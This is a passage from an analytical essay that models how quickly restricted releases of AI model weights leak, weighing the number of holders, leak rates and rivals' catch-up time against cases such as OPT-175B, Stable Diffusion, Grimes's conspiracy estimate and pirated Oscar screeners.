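With *r* = 2, cutting the number of holders from 5,000 to 40 gains almost five months, and making those 40 leak-proof gains only one more. A developer should therefore limit the number of recipients before spending heavily on their security, and should expect little from the extra security if rivals are close behind.

An older Epoch AI estimate, cited by Zhang, put open models six months to a year behind, or an *r* between 1 and 2. Most of the 2026 measurements of the lag in general ability and hacking were between three and seven months, or an *r* of roughly 2 to 4.

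Re-creation isn't really a matter of pure chance, because training a model takes time. If outsiders always needed exactly six months, the average wait with 40 leaky holders would be

(1 − e^(−0.4 × 0.5)) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 0.45 years

or 5.4 months, and a perfect gate would add little more than two weeks.

### How well the model fits

The values of *h* and *r* above are only illustrations, and the known cases imply very different ones. Stability AI's 1,000 recipients kept Stable Diffusion private for a week. One leak in about 19 recipient-years gives an *h* of about 5%. Meta's 668 organisations kept OPT-175B private for at least 17 months, or about 950 organisation-years. That implies an *h* of about 0.1% if the files posted in 2023 are genuine, and probably less if they aren't. If both models had the same true rate, a gap this wide in this direction would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

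So *h* depends on what is restricted as well as on who holds it. Suppose that a developer gives a model to 40 laboratories without knowing whether outsiders will want it. If they don't, *h* is 0.1% and the average wait for a leak is 25 years. If they do, *h* is 5% and the average wait is six months. Averaging the two leak rates gives a wait of about one year, which is wrong in both cases. If the two cases were equally likely at first, a year without a leak would raise the probability that outsiders don't want the model from 50% to about 88%.

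Holders also differ from one another, which the model can account for by adding up their separate rates. Choosing one careless laboratory with a rate of 30% a year adds about three times as much risk as choosing 39 careful ones with rates of 0.25% each, combined.

Holders aren't independent either. If all 40 use the same file server, one flaw may expose every copy on the same day. Leaks then come in clusters, so for the same average rate, the first tends to come later than the formula predicts.

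dbGaP offers a rare chance to estimate reliability from a full list of approvals. Its 38 violations are 0.09% of the approved requests, but many of them were not leaks. Some users published results before an agreed date. In another case, described in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), a submitted dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users had to destroy their copies. The count also leaves out violations that nobody noticed or reported, and one scientist may make several requests. Still, if 5,000 holders each leaked at 0.09% a year, the average wait would be only 81 days.

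A neighbouring field has measurements for *r*. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied a private stock of attack programs that exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers. The programs had an average life of 6.9 years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given year. At a constant rate of 5.7%, the average life would be about 17 years. The risk therefore apparently grows as a flaw gets older, which the simple model doesn't allow for.

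The head of a company that sells such programs told Motherboard that in his experience they lasted about a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the sample was small and possibly unusual, and that it measured how often flaws became public rather than how often a rival agency found them in secret. AI models now find thousands of flaws, so all these lifetimes are probably out of date.

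### Grimes and the 50-year secret

A well-known estimate makes large groups look far better at keeping secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed hidden. He used nearly the same model, in which each person has a constant yearly chance of exposing the conspiracy. He estimated that chance from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

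The last column applies each of his estimates to a restricted release with 5,000 holders:

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person | Average wait with 5,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million | 49 years |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million | 48 years |
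| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 10 months |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, to be generous to the conspirators, and still concluded that any plot needing hundreds of thousands of people would collapse within about four years. The same figure is misleading for someone planning a restricted release, because treating a cautious lower limit as a prediction implies that the restriction will last almost 50 years.

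The head counts are the weakest part. Robbins (2017) called them guesswork in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, because the PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff. Robbins thought the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the leak rate per person is a hundred times higher, and 5,000 people would keep a secret for about six months.

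Robbins also found a mathematical error. In some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same.

Hagen (2022) gives the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objecting that all three scandals had been exposed. Nobody can count undiscovered conspiracies, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. This bias has the opposite effect to the one in the head counts, and nobody knows which is larger. Grimes had raised the possibility himself but thought his other generous assumptions outweighed it.

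Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Other insiders had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but little happened because they couldn't prove it. This is a good objection to Grimes's argument about conspiracies, but it doesn't apply to leaked AI models, because anyone with the hardware can run the file and see that it works.

There are other reasons not to apply the estimate to model weights. NSA employees risk prison, and conspirators usually have something to hide, while a researcher who shares a model may think he is doing people a favour. Grimes's formula also limits the total rate of exposure to one a year, however many people are involved. The average wait is therefore at least a year, so the formula can't describe releases like LLaMA and Stable Diffusion, which leaked within about a week.

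### Why one copy may be enough

The model stops at the first leak, on the assumption that everybody then has the file. In 2002 four Microsoft employees, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, set out the case for that assumption. They were writing about songs, films and programs, and their argument has three premises:

1. Some users of any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.

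2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.

3. Fast connections link those people to one another.

If all three are true, a few skilled people can defeat the protection and everyone else can download what they release. Biddle and colleagues concluded that even sophisticated protection fails when copies spread freely, but that weak protection works well if people can share only within small, isolated groups.

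They applied the first premise only to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. So their argument doesn't show that a file given to 40 vetted laboratories must leak. But those laboratories can copy the file without breaking any copy protection, and once one of them releases it, how far it spreads depends on the other two premises.

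The size of a large model does little to weaken the third premise today. In 2002 most people still used 56-kilobit-per-second modems. Downloading the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 3.7 years at that speed, but takes 18 hours at 100 megabits per second.

Size does more to weaken the second premise, because people are less interested in a file they can't use. Biddle and colleagues listed five things a sharing network needs: a source of new copies, a way to send them, storage, a way to search, and devices that can play them. A home computer could play any song, but a very large model needs processors that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This hardware requirement is the best reason to think a leaked model might not reach everyone at once.

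A large model's size may not protect it for long. Toh and Jain point out that someone with a leaked copy can compress it and pass on the smaller version without the developer knowing. People soon compressed LLaMA's smallest version enough to run it on laptops. But a model with 405 billion weights would still take up about 200 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so most people would have to wait for better hardware or a smaller model of similar ability.

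It also protects against the wrong people if the developer mainly fears governments or large criminal groups, which can afford the hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore recommends that developers list the kinds of people who might use a model and estimate each group's chance of access with and without a release. It also recommends reviewing the decision if running the model becomes much cheaper or a foreign developer publishes new weights.

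### The cases nobody hears about

The table above probably contains too many failures, because leaks are more likely to make news than kept secrets, and this makes restrictions look weaker than they are. Averaging only the restrictions that have ended would add to this effect, because it would leave out the longest successes, which are still in force.

Undetected theft has the opposite effect, making restrictions look stronger than they are. Some entries marked "none known" may be wrong, and some times to first leak may be too long because an earlier thief kept quiet.

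Suppose developers make 100 restricted releases. Ten leak publicly, spies secretly copy 20, and 70 hold. Someone who reads only the news hears about the ten that leaked, so every release they know of has failed. Someone with a complete list of releases also knows of only ten failures, and calculates a failure rate of 10%. The true rate is 30%, but neither person can find it by counting more carefully, because the other 20 failures are secret.

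The successes also include many things that few people wanted, while famous leaks usually involve things that many people wanted. For a developer whose model is in high demand, LLaMA is probably a better guide than the average restricted release, because most restricted releases were in less demand.

A more complete count exists for Oscar-nominated films. Studios send Oscar voters advance copies called screeners, and Andy Baio, who tracks piracy, checks every nominated film each year, including those that don't leak. In 2003 and 2004, screeners of 89% of the nominated films leaked, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. The share later fell to 33%, and by 2021 it was below 10%, as TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* reported.

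Fewer screeners leaked, but in 2021 pirates still had a high-quality copy of every nominated film before the ceremony. TorrentFreak gives better protection some of the credit for the fall in leaks, but thinks streaming probably mattered much more, because it gave pirates a good copy on the day a film came out and they no longer needed the voters' discs. The fall in leaks therefore probably overstates how much the studios had improved at choosing trustworthy voters or protecting their discs.
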